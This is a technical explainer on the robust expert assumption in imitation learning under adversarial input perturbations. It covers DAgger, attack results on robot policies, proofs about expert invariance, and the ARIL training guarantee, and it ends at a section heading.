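# The robust expert assumption in imitation learning

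## Imitation learning when the learner's input is perturbed

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by copying an expert. The expert, or demonstrator, may be a person, a hand-written program or another trained policy. Engineers use the method for robot arms and for driving, where it is often easier to show good behaviour than to write down a numerical score for it. The trained programs can fail badly when their input changes a little, and researchers have tried to prove limits on how badly they fail. Some of the proofs rely on the robust expert assumption, which is that the expert would choose the same action if it received the changed input.

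### The basic setting

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a program to steer a kart in the racing game Super Tux Kart. The track floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. The kart moves at a fixed speed, and five times a second the program receives the game image and outputs a steering value between −1 and 1. A human player provided the correct steering for the program to copy.

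The *state* s is the situation at one step, here what the game image shows of the kart and the track. The *action* a is the steering value. A *policy* is a rule that turns states into actions. The expert's policy is π_e and the learner's is π. The *horizon* H is the number of steps in a run, about 1,000 for a lap. After action a_t in state s_t, the next state follows the distribution P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t). Each step has a *cost* C(s, a) between 0 and 1; for the kart, let it be 1 if the kart falls and 0 otherwise. J(π) is the expected total cost over H steps, here the expected number of falls per lap. The theory treats the image as the whole state, which is an idealisation with a real camera.

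The simplest way to train π is behaviour cloning, which records the expert and then fits π to the recorded pairs of state and action by supervised learning. The pairs come only from states that the expert visits. Let p be the share of those states in which the clone picks a different action from the expert's. Ross and colleagues guarantee that J(π) ≤ J(π_e) + H²p, and in some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of H. At each step the clone may make its first mistake, which takes it to states that the recordings do not cover, and from there it may incur the full cost on every remaining step. In the kart experiment, extra recorded laps did not help. The expert's laps were much alike, and few of them contained a recovery from a bad position.

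Interactive imitation closes this gap by letting the learner query the expert during training. Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), an algorithm that works in rounds. In the first round, the expert drives and the learner trains on the recording. In each later round, the learner drives, the expert labels every state the learner reached with the action the expert would have taken there, and the learner retrains on all the data collected so far. The user then keeps the policy that does best in validation. After 15 rounds, DAgger had produced a policy that never fell off the track. The expert has a harder task than in recording a demonstration, because the expert must also choose sensible actions for a kart that the learner has already steered to the edge.

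### Sensory and physical perturbations

An adversary is a function f that replaces each state s with a perturbed state f(s). Usually f(s) must lie within a distance ε of s, where ε is called the adversary's budget. For camera images, distance is commonly measured as the largest change in any pixel value, with values scaled from 0 to 1. Under attack, a learner with policy π acts on f(s) instead of s, so it behaves like the composite policy π∘f, defined by (π∘f)(s) = π(f(s)).

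A perturbation f can change either what the learner sees or the world itself. In a sensory perturbation, the learner sees f(s) while the world stays in s. For example, somebody tampers with the image sent to the steering program without changing the kart's position. In a physical perturbation, the world moves from s to f(s), as when a gust pushes the kart sideways and the image accurately shows its new position. Wang, Zhuang and colleagues (2022) tested their learners against both in *Adversarially Robust Imitation Learning*, calling them sensory and physical attacks.

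The difference is easy to see in the probability of a whole run s_1, a_1, …, s_H, a_H. Write ρ for the distribution of starting states. Under a sensory perturbation the probability of the run is

ρ(s_1) · Π_t π(a_t | f(s_t)) · Π_t P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

and under a physical one it is

ρ(s_1) · Π_t π(a_t | f(s_t)) · Π_t P(s_{t+1} | f(s_t), a_t).

The first product runs over all H steps and the second over the H − 1 transitions between them. The learner's part is the same in both lines. Under a sensory perturbation, each transition starts from s_t and the cost is C(s_t, a_t), while under a physical one they become f(s_t) and C(f(s_t), a_t).

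Under a sensory perturbation f, the attacked learner is equivalent to the policy π∘f acting in the unperturbed environment, so any theorem that holds for all policies also holds for it. A physical perturbation changes the dynamics, so these theorems don't carry over without further work.

### From wrong actions to extra cost

The most important theorem here is the performance difference lemma, which expresses the gap in total cost between two policies as a sum of one-step gaps. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) proved it for discounted rewards over an infinite horizon. Ross and colleagues used the finite-horizon version with costs, which is the one needed for the kart.

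Let Q_t(s, a) be the expert's cost-to-go: the expected cost from step t to the end if the action at step t is a and the expert takes over afterwards. For a learner under sensory perturbation, the lemma reads

J(π∘f) − J(π_e) = Σ_t E[ Q_t(s_t, π(f(s_t))) − Q_t(s_t, π_e(s_t)) ],

where t runs from 1 to H and the expectation is over the states s_t that the *attacked* learner visits.

To prove this, suppose the attacked learner acts for the first t steps and the expert acts for the rest. The expected cost is J(π_e) when t = 0, because the expert acts throughout, and J(π∘f) when t = H, because the learner does. Moving the handover from after step t − 1 to after step t changes only who chooses the action at step t, so the resulting change in expected cost is the t-th term of the sum. Adding all H changes gives J(π∘f) − J(π_e). The proof does not require the expert to be optimal, and a term is negative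 where the learner chooses a better action than the expert.

Now let u be the largest amount by which a single wrong action can raise the cost-to-go, in any state and at any step. Let p_f be the average rate, over the H steps, at which π(f(s_t)) differs from π_e(s_t). A term is zero when the two actions agree and at most u when they do not, so

J(π∘f) − J(π_e) ≤ Σ_t u · Pr[ π(f(s_t)) ≠ π_e(s_t) ]
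= H · u · p_f.

The extra cost is at most the product of the horizon, the largest cost of one wrong action, and the average rate of wrong actions.

Suppose, for illustration, that the attacked learner steers wrongly in 1% of the states it visits over a lap of 1,000 steps. In Super Tux Kart, the game puts a fallen kart back in the middle of the track, so one bad action should cause little more than one extra fall. With u = 1, the bound allows 10 extra falls per lap. On a track where the first fall ends the race and every remaining step counts as a loss, u can be as large as H. The bound is then 10,000 losses, which is uninformative because a lap can have at most 1,000. The size of u depends on whether the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes within a few steps.

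Because steering is continuous, two steering values will hardly ever agree exactly. The argument still holds if a small change in action can cause only a small change in cost-to-go. The average distance between the two actions then replaces p_f, and the cost per unit of distance replaces u.

DAgger is designed to keep the error rate low in the states the learner itself visits, which is the rate the lemma needs. Ross and colleagues prove that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to u·H, at least one of DAgger's policies has an extra cost of at most u·H times the error rate of the best policy in the learner's class, plus a constant. But that result is for clean inputs, and a tiny error rate on clean runs does not bound p_f, because an adversary changes the learner's inputs directly and, through the actions that follow, the states the learner reaches.

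### How much damage cloned policies suffer

In *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025) compared five behaviour cloning algorithms under sensory perturbation and found that the damage was large. Vanilla behaviour cloning fits a neural network that maps each input straight to an action. LSTM-GMM adds a memory of earlier inputs and predicts a spread of possible actions. Implicit behaviour cloning learns a score for every pair of state and action, then searches for the action with the best score. Diffusion Policy starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a sequence of actions. VQ-BeT is a transformer, the architecture behind language models, that predicts coded chunks of movement.

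All five learned from recordings of proficient human operators to control a simulated robot arm in tasks from the Robomimic benchmark. The arm picks up a cube in Lift, moves a soda can from one bin to another in Can, and fits a square nut over a rod in Square. The adversary knew the policy's parameters and prepared one fixed pattern in advance, which it added to every camera image. It did not change the robot's readings of its own joints. The perturbation budget was ε = 0.0625, or 16 of 256 brightness levels. Each success rate in the table comes from 150 runs, with 50 starting positions for each of three random seeds.

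| Success without → with the attack | Lift | Can | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla behaviour cloning | 97% → 7% | 76% → 0% | 50% → 0% |
| LSTM-GMM | 95% → 0% | 90% → 5% | 51% → 0% |
| Implicit behaviour cloning | 76% → 69% | 2% → 1% | 0% → 1% |
| Diffusion Policy | 100% → 47% | 97% → 0% | 96% → 1% |
| VQ-BeT | 100% → 41% | 97% → 1% | 59% → 2% |

The evidence that implicit cloning is robust comes from one task, Lift. On Can and Square it almost never succeeded even without perturbation, so its success rate could hardly fall. The Lift figures of 47% and 41% are also uncertain, because the standard deviations across seeds were about 35 percentage points.

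The harm depends far more on the direction of the perturbation than on its size. When Kalra and colleagues added random noise within the same budget, Diffusion Policy still succeeded in 96% or more of runs on every task, although LSTM-GMM's success on Lift fell to 41%. The adversary also did not always need the parameters of the policy it was attacking. A perturbation prepared against a diffusion policy left vanilla cloning with 1% success on Can and 4% on Square, although on Lift such transferred perturbations had little effect on any policy except LSTM-GMM.

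The paper attributes the difference between tasks to the margin for error, which is wide when lifting a cube and narrow when fitting a nut over a rod. In the bound, u is probably larger for the nut task. A fixed pattern is a restricted adversary. The worst f with the same budget can choose a different change for every state, so it does at least as much harm as the most harmful fixed pattern.

Newer and larger policies have the same weakness in a milder form. Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them in 93,800 simulated episodes, covering 40 household-style tasks and 22 kinds of disturbance at three strengths each. The models' success rates were between 79% and 97% on clean runs and between 40% and 63% across the disturbed runs. Some of the disturbances, such as delayed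 commands or heavier objects, are not sensory, but the models kept an average of only 55% of their clean success under the ten visual ones. Covering part of the image was the most harmful of the 22 and left them with 33%.

Those disturbances imitate ordinary faults such as blur, splashes on the lens and poor light, and were not chosen by an adversary, so the figures are weak evidence about the worst case. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) reports a small test of adversarial patches on a physical robot, with 50 trials per condition. Success fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another.

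The lemma compares the learner's action on the perturbed state with the expert's action on the *clean* state. But experts also act on what they see. At its strongest setting, the covering in Chen and colleagues' benchmark hides 40% of the image, and a human operator who saw only that image might not know where the can is either. A faint pixel pattern would probably not affect the same operator. The gap between π(f(s)) and π_e(s) can therefore arise because the learner departs from what the expert would do on f(s), or because the expert itself acts differently on f(s) than on s. The second cause depends only on the expert. Both groups used existing demonstrations or policies, and neither showed the perturbed images to a demonstrator, so their success rates do not measure what the expert would have done on the same perturbed input.

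## What it means to call an expert robust

Wang and colleagues define a robust expert with one equation. An expert is robust to a class of adversaries if

π_e(f(s)) = π_e(s) for every state s and every adversary f in the class.

This property, called action invariance, means that no allowed perturbation changes the expert's action in any state. If the class of perturbations contains every function that moves a state by at most ε, the expert must take the same action in any two states within ε of each other. The requirement is weaker for a smaller class, such as one containing only the fixed pattern that Kalra and colleagues added to every camera image. In that case, the expert would only need to act the same with the pattern as without it.

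The definition of a robust expert is counterfactual because it concerns how the expert would act if shown a perturbed state. In ARIL, the training method that Wang and colleagues propose, the learner and the adversary train in turns. The adversary learns to choose perturbations that lead the learner into wrong actions, while the learner receives the perturbed state f(s) and learns to copy an expert who always labels the clean state s. The training data therefore consist of pairs (f(s), π_e(s)) and never include π_e(f(s)). Two experts who agree on every clean state would produce the same data and the same learner, even if one of them couldn't act correctly when shown a perturbed image. The paper's theorem assumes that the expert's actions are invariant to the perturbations, but the algorithm neither checks nor enforces this.

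Ordinary demonstrations can still refute the assumption when a perturbed state may coincide with another clean one. In that case, the assumption is false if a deterministic expert acted differently in two recorded states within ε of each other. Consecutive steps of a recording often provide such a pair when the state is a short list of numbers, such as position and speed.

### Exact invariance forces a constant policy

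If the state space is connected (it does not fall into separate pieces) and the adversary may shift any state to any other within ε, then only a constant policy is invariant.

To prove this, let s and s′ be any two states, and join them by a chain s = z_0, z_1, …, z_n = s′ in which each state lies within ε of the one before. Such a chain exists because otherwise the states reachable from s would all be more than ε away from the rest, and the space would be in two pieces. An adversary may replace each state in the chain by the next, so invariance gives π_e(z_i) = π_e(z_{i+1}) for every i < n, and therefore π_e(s) = π_e(s′). Since s and s′ were arbitrary, the expert takes the same action in every state.

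A smaller ε only lengthens the chain. With ε = 1 cm, 600 steps still connect a kart 3 m left of the centre line to one 3 m right of it, so an invariant expert would have to steer both the same way.

The same obstacle exists for classifiers. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, consider balls of radius ε around the data points. If the balls form one connected region and the data points don't all have the same label, no classifier can give every point in a ball the label of the data point at its center.

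In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards instead of an expert, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the optimal action stays the same throughout the ε-ball around every state. By the chain argument, the same action would then have to be optimal everywhere on a connected state space. But the paper also proves that if the value of each action varies continuously almost everywhere, the assumption can fail only at states within ε of a state where two actions tie for best, or of a set of zero volume where the values jump.

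Li and colleagues argue that ties are rare in complex tasks and estimate the volume of the exceptions at about ε^d for a state with d coordinates. That estimate seems too optimistic, because it fits isolated points, but a boundary between two actions is normally a surface. In a ten-dimensional cube of side 1 with a flat boundary across the middle, the states within ε = 0.01 of the boundary fill 2% of the volume, whereas ε^d is 10⁻²⁰. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes optimal policies similarly. Every neighbourhood of a boundary state contains states with different optimal actions, while deep inside a region with a single optimal action, that action is better than the second best by a clear margin.

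### Where invariance is possible

An expert can be invariant without being constant if the states that require different actions are far enough apart. For example, a driver must stop at a stop sign but not at a speed limit sign. The two signs differ so much in colour and shape that no faint pixel pattern turns one into the other. Changing one into the other in small steps would produce pictures that are half one sign and half the other, which don't occur on the road. The clean states therefore form separate clusters, and the expert can take one action throughout each.

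A gap of more than ε is enough if every f(s) must be a possible clean state. If the adversary can also produce pictures between clean states, it can turn two clean states into the same midpoint, so the gap must exceed 2ε.

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, illustrate this with points drawn from two squares that lie 2 units apart. They made 30% of the labels wrong at random, so no classifier can have an error rate below 30%. When they trained linear classifiers to resist perturbations of size up to ε, the error rate on unperturbed points stayed at 30% for every ε up to 1, half the gap. Beyond that it could rise if the training gave enough weight to perturbed points. Their condition for avoiding this increase is action invariance with one exception: the best classifier's answer must not change anywhere within ε of a data point, except on a set of points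 with probability zero.

Some real data have such gaps. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) found that, in four image datasets, the distance between images of different classes is much larger than the size of the perturbations usually used in experiments. But those datasets are finite sets of pictures with a fixed list of labels, while a driver's view changes continuously. As the car approaches a stop sign, the sign gradually grows in the image, and at some point the driver starts to brake. The frames just before and after that point may be very similar, even if the stop sign looks very different from all other signs.

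Invariance is also possible if the adversary can change only some coordinates. Suppose the state is s = (x, y) and the adversary can perturb only y. Each step of a chain then leaves x unchanged, so the expert can respond freely to x but must ignore y wherever the possible values of y are connected. An expert that used only the robot's joint readings would be invariant to the camera attack of Kalra and colleagues, but it could not find a soda can whose position is visible only in the image.

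### Two simple experts

Consider a driver program that brakes when an obstacle is less than 20 m ahead. The state is the distance d in metres, and the action is 1 for braking and 0 for not braking:

π_e(d) = 1 if d < 20, and 0 otherwise.

If the adversary can shift the distance reading by up to ε = 0.5 m, no allowed shift changes the action at 30 m or at 10 m. At 20.2 m the program does not brake, but it would if the reading were shifted to 19.9 m. The action can change at any distance from 19.5 m up to, but not including, 20.5 m, a band of width 2ε. The program is therefore not an invariant expert, although it behaves like one outside the band.

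*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) introduces terms for two sets of allowed perturbed inputs around each input. The oracle-invariant set contains those that keep the correct label, and the oracle-sensitive set contains those that change it. For the braking program at 20.2 m, readings from 19.7 m to just under 20 m are oracle-sensitive, and readings from 20 m to 20.7 m are oracle-invariant. An expert is invariant at a state if the oracle-sensitive set there is empty.

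Now consider a program that steers in proportion to the car's sideways offset:

π_e(x) = −k·x,

where x is the distance in metres to the right of the lane's centre and negative values steer left. With k = 0.5 per metre, a car 1 m to the right steers at −0.5. If the adversary shifts x by 0.1 m, the steering changes by 0.05. This happens at every offset until the steering reaches its limit. With limits of −1 and 1, as in the kart game, the wheel is fully turned from 2 m outwards, and beyond 2.1 m no allowed shift matters.

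Neither program meets the definition, though both could drive perfectly well. The braking program violates it only in a narrow band of states, where its action changes completely, while the steering program violates it slightly almost everywhere in the lane.

### Other properties called robustness

An expert's competence is separate from its invariance. Competence means a low expected cost J(π_e) on clean inputs. A program that always steers straight ahead is perfectly invariant but incompetent, because it leaves the track at the first bend.

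Researchers also use "robust" for learning methods that tolerate bad training data. *Divide and Repair* (2023), for example, deals with imitation learning from adversarial demonstrations. Gourdeau and colleagues describe the standard distinction between poisoning attacks, which alter the training data, and evasion attacks, which alter the input when the trained program is in use. The adversary f carries out an evasion attack. A learning method's ability to discard false demonstrations is no evidence about what an honest expert would do on f(s).

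The meaning of "robust" most at odds with invariance is recovery from disturbances. If a gust pushes the car 1 m to the right, the steering program turns left and brings it back. An expert whose action didn't depend on the offset would let the car drift. *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning* (2023) considers an adversary that disturbs the dynamics while the learner runs, and models the demonstrations as runs with ordinary noise but no adversary. In that setting, closed-loop stability determines whether the effect of a disturbance dies out, and a stable controller usually has to react to small displacements.

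### Measuring the expert's sensitivity

A weaker assumption allows the expert's action to change and limits how much it does. Let D(a, a′) be the distance between two actions. For the braking program it is 1 if the actions differ and 0 if they agree, and for steering it is the difference between the two values. In a single state, the expert's sensitivity to f is D(π_e(f(s)), π_e(s)). There are several ways to combine this quantity over states:

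| Version | Definition |
|---|---|
| Supremum | the largest value of D(π_e(f(s)), π_e(s)) over all states s and all allowed f |
| Average over the expert's visits | (1/H) · Σ_t E[ D(π_e(f(s_t)), π_e(s_t)) ], with s_t from runs of π_e |
| Average over the attacked learner's visits | (1/H) · Σ_t E[ D(π_e(f(s_t)), π_e(s_t)) ], with s_t from runs of π∘f |

The supremum is the strictest measure, since it bounds both averages for any learner and any allowed f. But a single bad state can determine it. The supremum is 0.05 for the steering program and 1, the largest possible value, for the braking program, even though the braking program is insensitive at almost every distance.

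The averages can differ greatly. Suppose the braking expert approaches an obstacle at 10 m/s and makes five decisions a second. It moves 2 m between decisions, so it spends at most one step of the approach in the 1 m band. If a run has 1,000 steps and one such approach, the average over the expert's visits is at most 0.001. Now suppose the attacked learner ends up following another car at a steady 20.2 m while the adversary makes the reading 19.9 m. The expert's action would change at nearly every step, so the average over the attacked learner's visits would be close to 1.

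The average over the attacked learner's visits is the natural one for bounding J(π∘f), because the performance difference lemma uses the same states. The plain symbol ε_e denotes this average. It is also the hardest to measure, because the researcher has to train a learner, attack it, and ask the expert about the states the learner reached, with and without the perturbation. The average over the expert's visits needs only recorded demonstrations and the expert's responses to perturbed copies of them.

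A Lipschitz bound limits the sensitivity in proportion to the size of the perturbation. If

D(π_e(s), π_e(s′)) ≤ L · d(s, s′) for all states s and s′,

where d is the distance between states, then a perturbation of size ε changes the action by at most Lε, and all three versions in the table are at most Lε. This condition does not force the policy to be constant. Each step of the chain may now change the action by up to Lε, and over many steps these changes can add up to a large one.

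The steering program has L = k = 0.5 per metre. The braking program has no finite L. Two distances a millimetre apart on either side of 20 m lead to different actions, which gives a ratio of 1,000 per metre, and closer pairs give larger ratios. Any deterministic expert that chooses from a finite list of actions on a connected state space also has no finite L, unless it always chooses the same action.

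*Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) also defines a local Lipschitz constant, the largest such ratio between a given state and any other state within ε of it. The paper applies it to learners, but it works equally well for experts. For the braking program it is zero outside the band, so it still shows that the program is insensitive there.

A stochastic expert assigns a probability to each action, so we should compare the distributions π_e(· | f(s)) and π_e(· | s). A common measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of actions. Suppose a driver's probability of braking rises linearly from 0 at 25 m to 1 at 15 m. A shift of 0.5 m changes this probability by at most 0.05. The driver therefore satisfies a Lipschitz bound with L = 0.1 per metre, even though the only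 actions are braking and not braking.

Comparing single sampled actions would confuse randomness with sensitivity to perturbations. At 20 m this driver brakes half the time, so two independent decisions on the same unperturbed reading disagree with probability one half. Wu and colleagues point out that total variation can only be 0 or 1 for deterministic policies, so it would treat a steering change of 0.05 like a full turn of the wheel. They use the Euclidean distance between actions for such policies.

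### Three ways to count a learner's error

An expert's sensitivity affects how one should measure the learner's error under attack. As *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) notes, there is no universally agreed definition of the risk that a classifier faces from an adversary. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions by what each compares with the classifier's answer on the perturbed input. The same scheme gives three losses for imitation learning:

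| Loss | Learner's action on f(s) compared with | Formula | Diochnos and colleagues | Gourdeau and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-target | the expert's on s | D(π(f(s)), π_e(s)) | corrupted instance | constant in the ball |
| Perturbed-target | the expert's on f(s) | D(π(f(s)), π_e(f(s))) | error region | exact in the ball |
| Self-change | the learner's on s | D(π(f(s)), π(s)) | prediction change | – |

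The clean-target and perturbed-target losses are equal for every learner exactly when the expert is invariant. By the triangle inequality, they differ by at most D(π_e(f(s)), π_e(s)), the expert's own sensitivity, which is zero if the expert is invariant. Conversely, if the losses are equal for every learner, they are equal for a perfect copy of the expert. The copy's perturbed-target loss is zero and its clean-target loss is D(π_e(f(s)), π_e(s)), so the expert's sensitivity must be zero. Diochnos and colleagues call the corresponding condition for classifiers "truth proximity".

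The two standards can also agree by accident for a particular learner. If the expert would brake on s and coast on f(s), a learner that accelerates is wrong by both.

When the expert isn't invariant, even a perfect copy has a positive clean-target loss. Gourdeau and colleagues give an extreme example, the parity function, whose output depends on whether a chosen set of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Flipping any bit in the set changes the output, so against an adversary that can flip one bit, the correct function has an error rate of 100% measured against its own output on the clean input.

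The self-change loss does not involve the expert at all, and a learner that always takes the same action has a self-change loss of zero. It becomes informative in combination with the learner's accuracy on clean states, because

D(π(f(s)), π_e(s)) ≤ D(π(f(s)), π(s)) + D(π(s), π_e(s)).

The right-hand side is the self-change loss plus the ordinary imitation error. It does not contain π_e(f(s)), so the inequality holds for any expert, invariant or not.

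Several theorists prefer the perturbed-target loss for classification. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022) adopts it because the inputs in its problems often lie near a decision boundary, where a small change can alter the correct label. Suggala and colleagues want to count a perturbation as adversarial only if a reference classifier, such as a human viewer, gives the same label before and after it. Otherwise, they argue, the classifier would be penalised for changing its prediction when the correct label had changed.

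An experiment with handwritten digits shows how far the losses can diverge. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) examined a classifier that was proved to label 87% of the test images correctly under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. Its clean-target error rate was thus at most 13%. They then altered digits by hand, within the same limit, so that people would read them as different digits. On these images the classifier agreed with the human readers only 12% of the time. The limit of 0.4 is more than six times the budget in the robot-arm attacks of Kalra and colleagues, so the experiment does not imply that people would react to those attacks.

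For a controller, the appropriate loss depends on what the adversary has changed. A sensory perturbation leaves the world in state s, so the controller should still match π_e(s), and the clean-target loss is appropriate. Similarly, if somebody tampers with the scan of a cheque, a classifier should still report the original digit, because the cheque itself hasn't changed. Under a physical perturbation, the expert would face f(s) itself and choose π_e(f(s)), so the perturbed-target loss is appropriate.

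The theorists' objection to the clean-target loss still applies under sensory perturbation, because it may be impossible to make that loss small. When the braking program's sensor reads 20 m, the true distance may be 19.7 m, where the expert brakes, or 20.3 m, where it does not. A learner that receives only the reading must get one case wrong, which is called a label conflict. An invariant expert rules out such conflicts. If an adversary can turn two clean states into the same input, the expert must take the same action on that input as it does in each clean state. A perfect copy of the expert then has zero clean-target loss under every allowed f.

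## The guarantee built on a robust expert

If the expert is invariant, a learner can in principle match the expert's clean actions on every perturbed input. Wang and colleagues proposed Adversarially Robust Imitation Learning (ARIL) to train such a learner, and gave a theorem that bounds how far the learner under attack can depart from the expert.

### How ARIL trains a learner

ARIL is DAgger with an adversary added. Round i begins with the current learner π_i and has five steps:

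1. Train an adversary f_i against π_i. At each step the adversary earns a reward equal to the disagreement between the learner's action on the perturbed state, π_i(f_i(s)), and the expert's action on the clean one, π_e(s). It learns to maximise the total over a run.
2. Run the learner under attack, so that it acts on f_i(s) while the world stays in s.
3. Ask the expert for its action π_e(s) in every clean state s that the run visited.
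4. Store each label with the perturbed state, as the pair (f_i(s), π_e(s)).
5. Retrain on the pairs from all rounds so far. The result is π_{i+1}.

With a budget of zero, f_i(s) = s and the procedure is ordinary DAgger.

The proportional steering program from the previous section gives an example of the stored pairs. Suppose the car is 1 m right of centre, where the expert steers at −0.5, and the adversary changes the reading to 0.9 m. ARIL stores the pair (0.9, −0.5), although the expert would steer at −0.45 if the car were really 0.9 m from the centre. If the car is later 0.8 m from the centre and the adversary again makes the reading 0.9 m, ARIL stores (0.9, −0.4). The learner can't fit both pairs, so its best prediction under a squared loss is the average, −0.45, which is off by 0.05 each time.

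Step 1 is a reinforcement learning problem. For a fixed learner, the adversary's choice in state s is the perturbed state f(s), and the next state then follows the distribution

Σ_a π_i(a | f(s)) · P(s′ | s, a).

For the adversary, the learner is part of the environment. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used this construction to attack policies trained by reinforcement learning, with the adversary earning the negative of the policy's reward. ARIL's adversary is rewarded for disagreement instead.

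The adversary has to look ahead because the learner's actions affect which states come next. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021), Sun, Zheng and colleagues call an attack "myopic" if it only tries to spoil the current action. A stronger attack may accept a smaller error now to steer the learner towards states where it will do badly later.

ARIL also needs an expert who can label many states. This is easy when the expert is a program in a simulator and much harder when it is a person. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (2026), for example, the expert operates a da Vinci surgical robot by hand, and the attacker alters only the endoscope image. Applying ARIL there would require the operator to supply the correct movement for every state that the robot reached under attack. *Inner Product Regularization for Imitation Learning* (2026) reviews a family of methods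 that need no extra labels and instead penalise the learner during training for reacting strongly to changes in its input.

### The premises of the theorem

The theorem concerns the learner's clean-target loss under attack, averaged over the states that the attacked learner visits. Write it as

δ(π, f) = (1/H) · Σ_t E[ D(π(f(s_t)), π_e(s_t)) ], with s_t from runs of π∘f.

The worst-case disagreement of π is the largest value of δ(π, f) over all allowed adversaries f. Wang and colleagues bound it under four premises.

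The guarantee requires a no-regret learner, meaning one whose regret, γ_N, shrinks to zero (or below) as the number of rounds N grows. Regret is the learner's average loss over the N rounds minus the average loss of the single policy that would have done best over all of them. Ross and colleagues rely on a known result that retraining on all past data has this no-regret property if the loss is strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped with no flat directions). The loss of a neural network is not convex in the network's weights, so the no-regret property is an assumption for the networks that ARIL trains.

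Realizability is also necessary: the learner's class must contain a policy that acts like the expert.

The adversary f_i in each round must be nearly optimal, meaning that no allowed f may cause a disagreement that exceeds the one from f_i by more than ε_rl. The subscript stands for reinforcement learning, which produces the adversary.

Finally, the expert must be robust, meaning that the perturbations change its actions by at most ε_e on average. An invariant expert has ε_e = 0.

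After enough rounds, ARIL has produced a policy whose worst-case disagreement is at most ε_rl + ε_e. If realizability fails, the bound gains a third term, ε_a, for the error of the best approximation to the expert within the class.

### Where the proof uses the expert's robustness

In round i, the loss of any policy π on the new data is

L_i(π) = E_i[ D(π(f_i(s)), π_e(s)) ],

where E_i averages over the clean states s that π_i visited under the attack f_i. For the current learner, L_i(π_i) is the same as δ(π_i, f_i). By the no-regret premise, every policy π* in the class satisfies

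(1/N) · Σ_i L_i(π_i) ≤ (1/N) · Σ_i L_i(π*) + γ_N.

So the learner does almost as well, on average, as any fixed policy one cares to compare it with. The proof takes the expert as that policy, which realizability permits. Its loss in round i is

L_i(π_e) = E_i[ D(π_e(f_i(s)), π_e(s)) ].

**This is the only step that uses the robustness of the expert.** The expert's loss as a comparison policy is its own sensitivity to the attack. In DAgger the corresponding term is D(π_e(s), π_e(s)), which is zero for any deterministic expert. In ARIL it is zero only if the expert's action survives the perturbation in the states that the attacked learners visited. Let ε_e be the average of this term over the N rounds. Then

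(1/N) · Σ_i L_i(π_i) ≤ ε_e + γ_N.

The last step extends the bound on disagreement from the adversaries that ARIL trained to the worst allowed ones. By the third premise, no allowed adversary can raise the disagreement of π_i above L_i(π_i) + ε_rl. The worst-case disagreements of the N learners therefore average at most ε_rl + ε_e + γ_N, so at least one learner's worst-case disagreement is within this bound. The term γ_N goes to zero as N grows.

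The proof uses less than the strict definition of a robust expert. It relies on the expert being robust only to the adversaries f_1, …, f_N that training produced, and only in the states they led to. The bound still holds if the expert would react wildly to some other perturbation, or in a state that no attacked learner reached.

It also uses slightly more than realizability on clean states. The comparison policy has to act on f_i(s), which may be an image that could never occur without tampering. A policy that copies the expert in every clean state could do anything at all on such an image. The proof needs a policy in the class that matches the expert there too. If the closest policy π* does not match exactly, the triangle inequality splits its loss:

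D(π*(f_i(s)), π_e(s)) ≤ D(π*(f_i(s)), π_e(f_i(s))) + D(π_e(f_i(s)), π_e(s)).

Averaged over states and rounds, the first term on the right plays the part of ε_a and the second is ε_e.

Without realizability, the no-regret premise may also fail, and adding ε_a does not fix that. Li and Zhang (2022), in *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification*, proved that for any horizon of at least three steps, there is a task, an expert and a policy class for which no learner that plays one policy from the class per round can be a no-regret learner. Its average regret stays above a fixed positive level however long it trains. Their construction has no adversary, but an adversary can produce the same kind of problem through label conflicts, which may leave no policy in the class that fits all the stored pairs, even if the class contains the expert.

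Li and Zhang avoid the difficulty by letting the learner mix several policies at random. A strongly convex loss also avoids it, since its regret vanishes even when no policy fits. They point out, however, that the policy with the lowest convex loss can be very different from the one with the fewest wrong actions.

### A sensitive expert does not always spoil the result

The expert is a convenient comparison policy, but another policy may do better on the stored pairs. Suppose the braking program with the 20 m threshold only ever encounters obstacles at 18 to 19.8 m or at 25 to 30 m. A shift of 0.5 m turns 19.8 m into 20.3 m, where the expert would not brake, so the expert is sensitive and ε_e can be positive. A learner that brakes below 22 m still gets every label right, because no allowed shift moves a near obstacle above 22 m or a far one below it.

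Invariance is therefore sufficient for a small loss but not necessary. ARIL can succeed with a sensitive expert if the learner can still determine the right action for the clean state from the perturbed inputs. In the steering example, the learner cannot quite do this, so it has an error of 0.05.

An engineer can also use most of the theorem without assuming anything about the expert. ARIL collects the labels π_e(s) and the learner's actions on f_i(s) in every round, so the engineer can estimate L_i(π_i) directly from fresh runs. The learner's worst-case disagreement is then at most that measured loss plus ε_rl, apart from sampling error. The expert's robustness is a reason to expect a small loss before training, and the measurement replaces that assumption afterward.

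The remaining gap, ε_rl, is hard to measure because doing so would require knowing the worst attack. A weak adversary produces a low measured loss and a large ε_rl, so training can look successful only because the adversary is weak.

### From disagreement to cost

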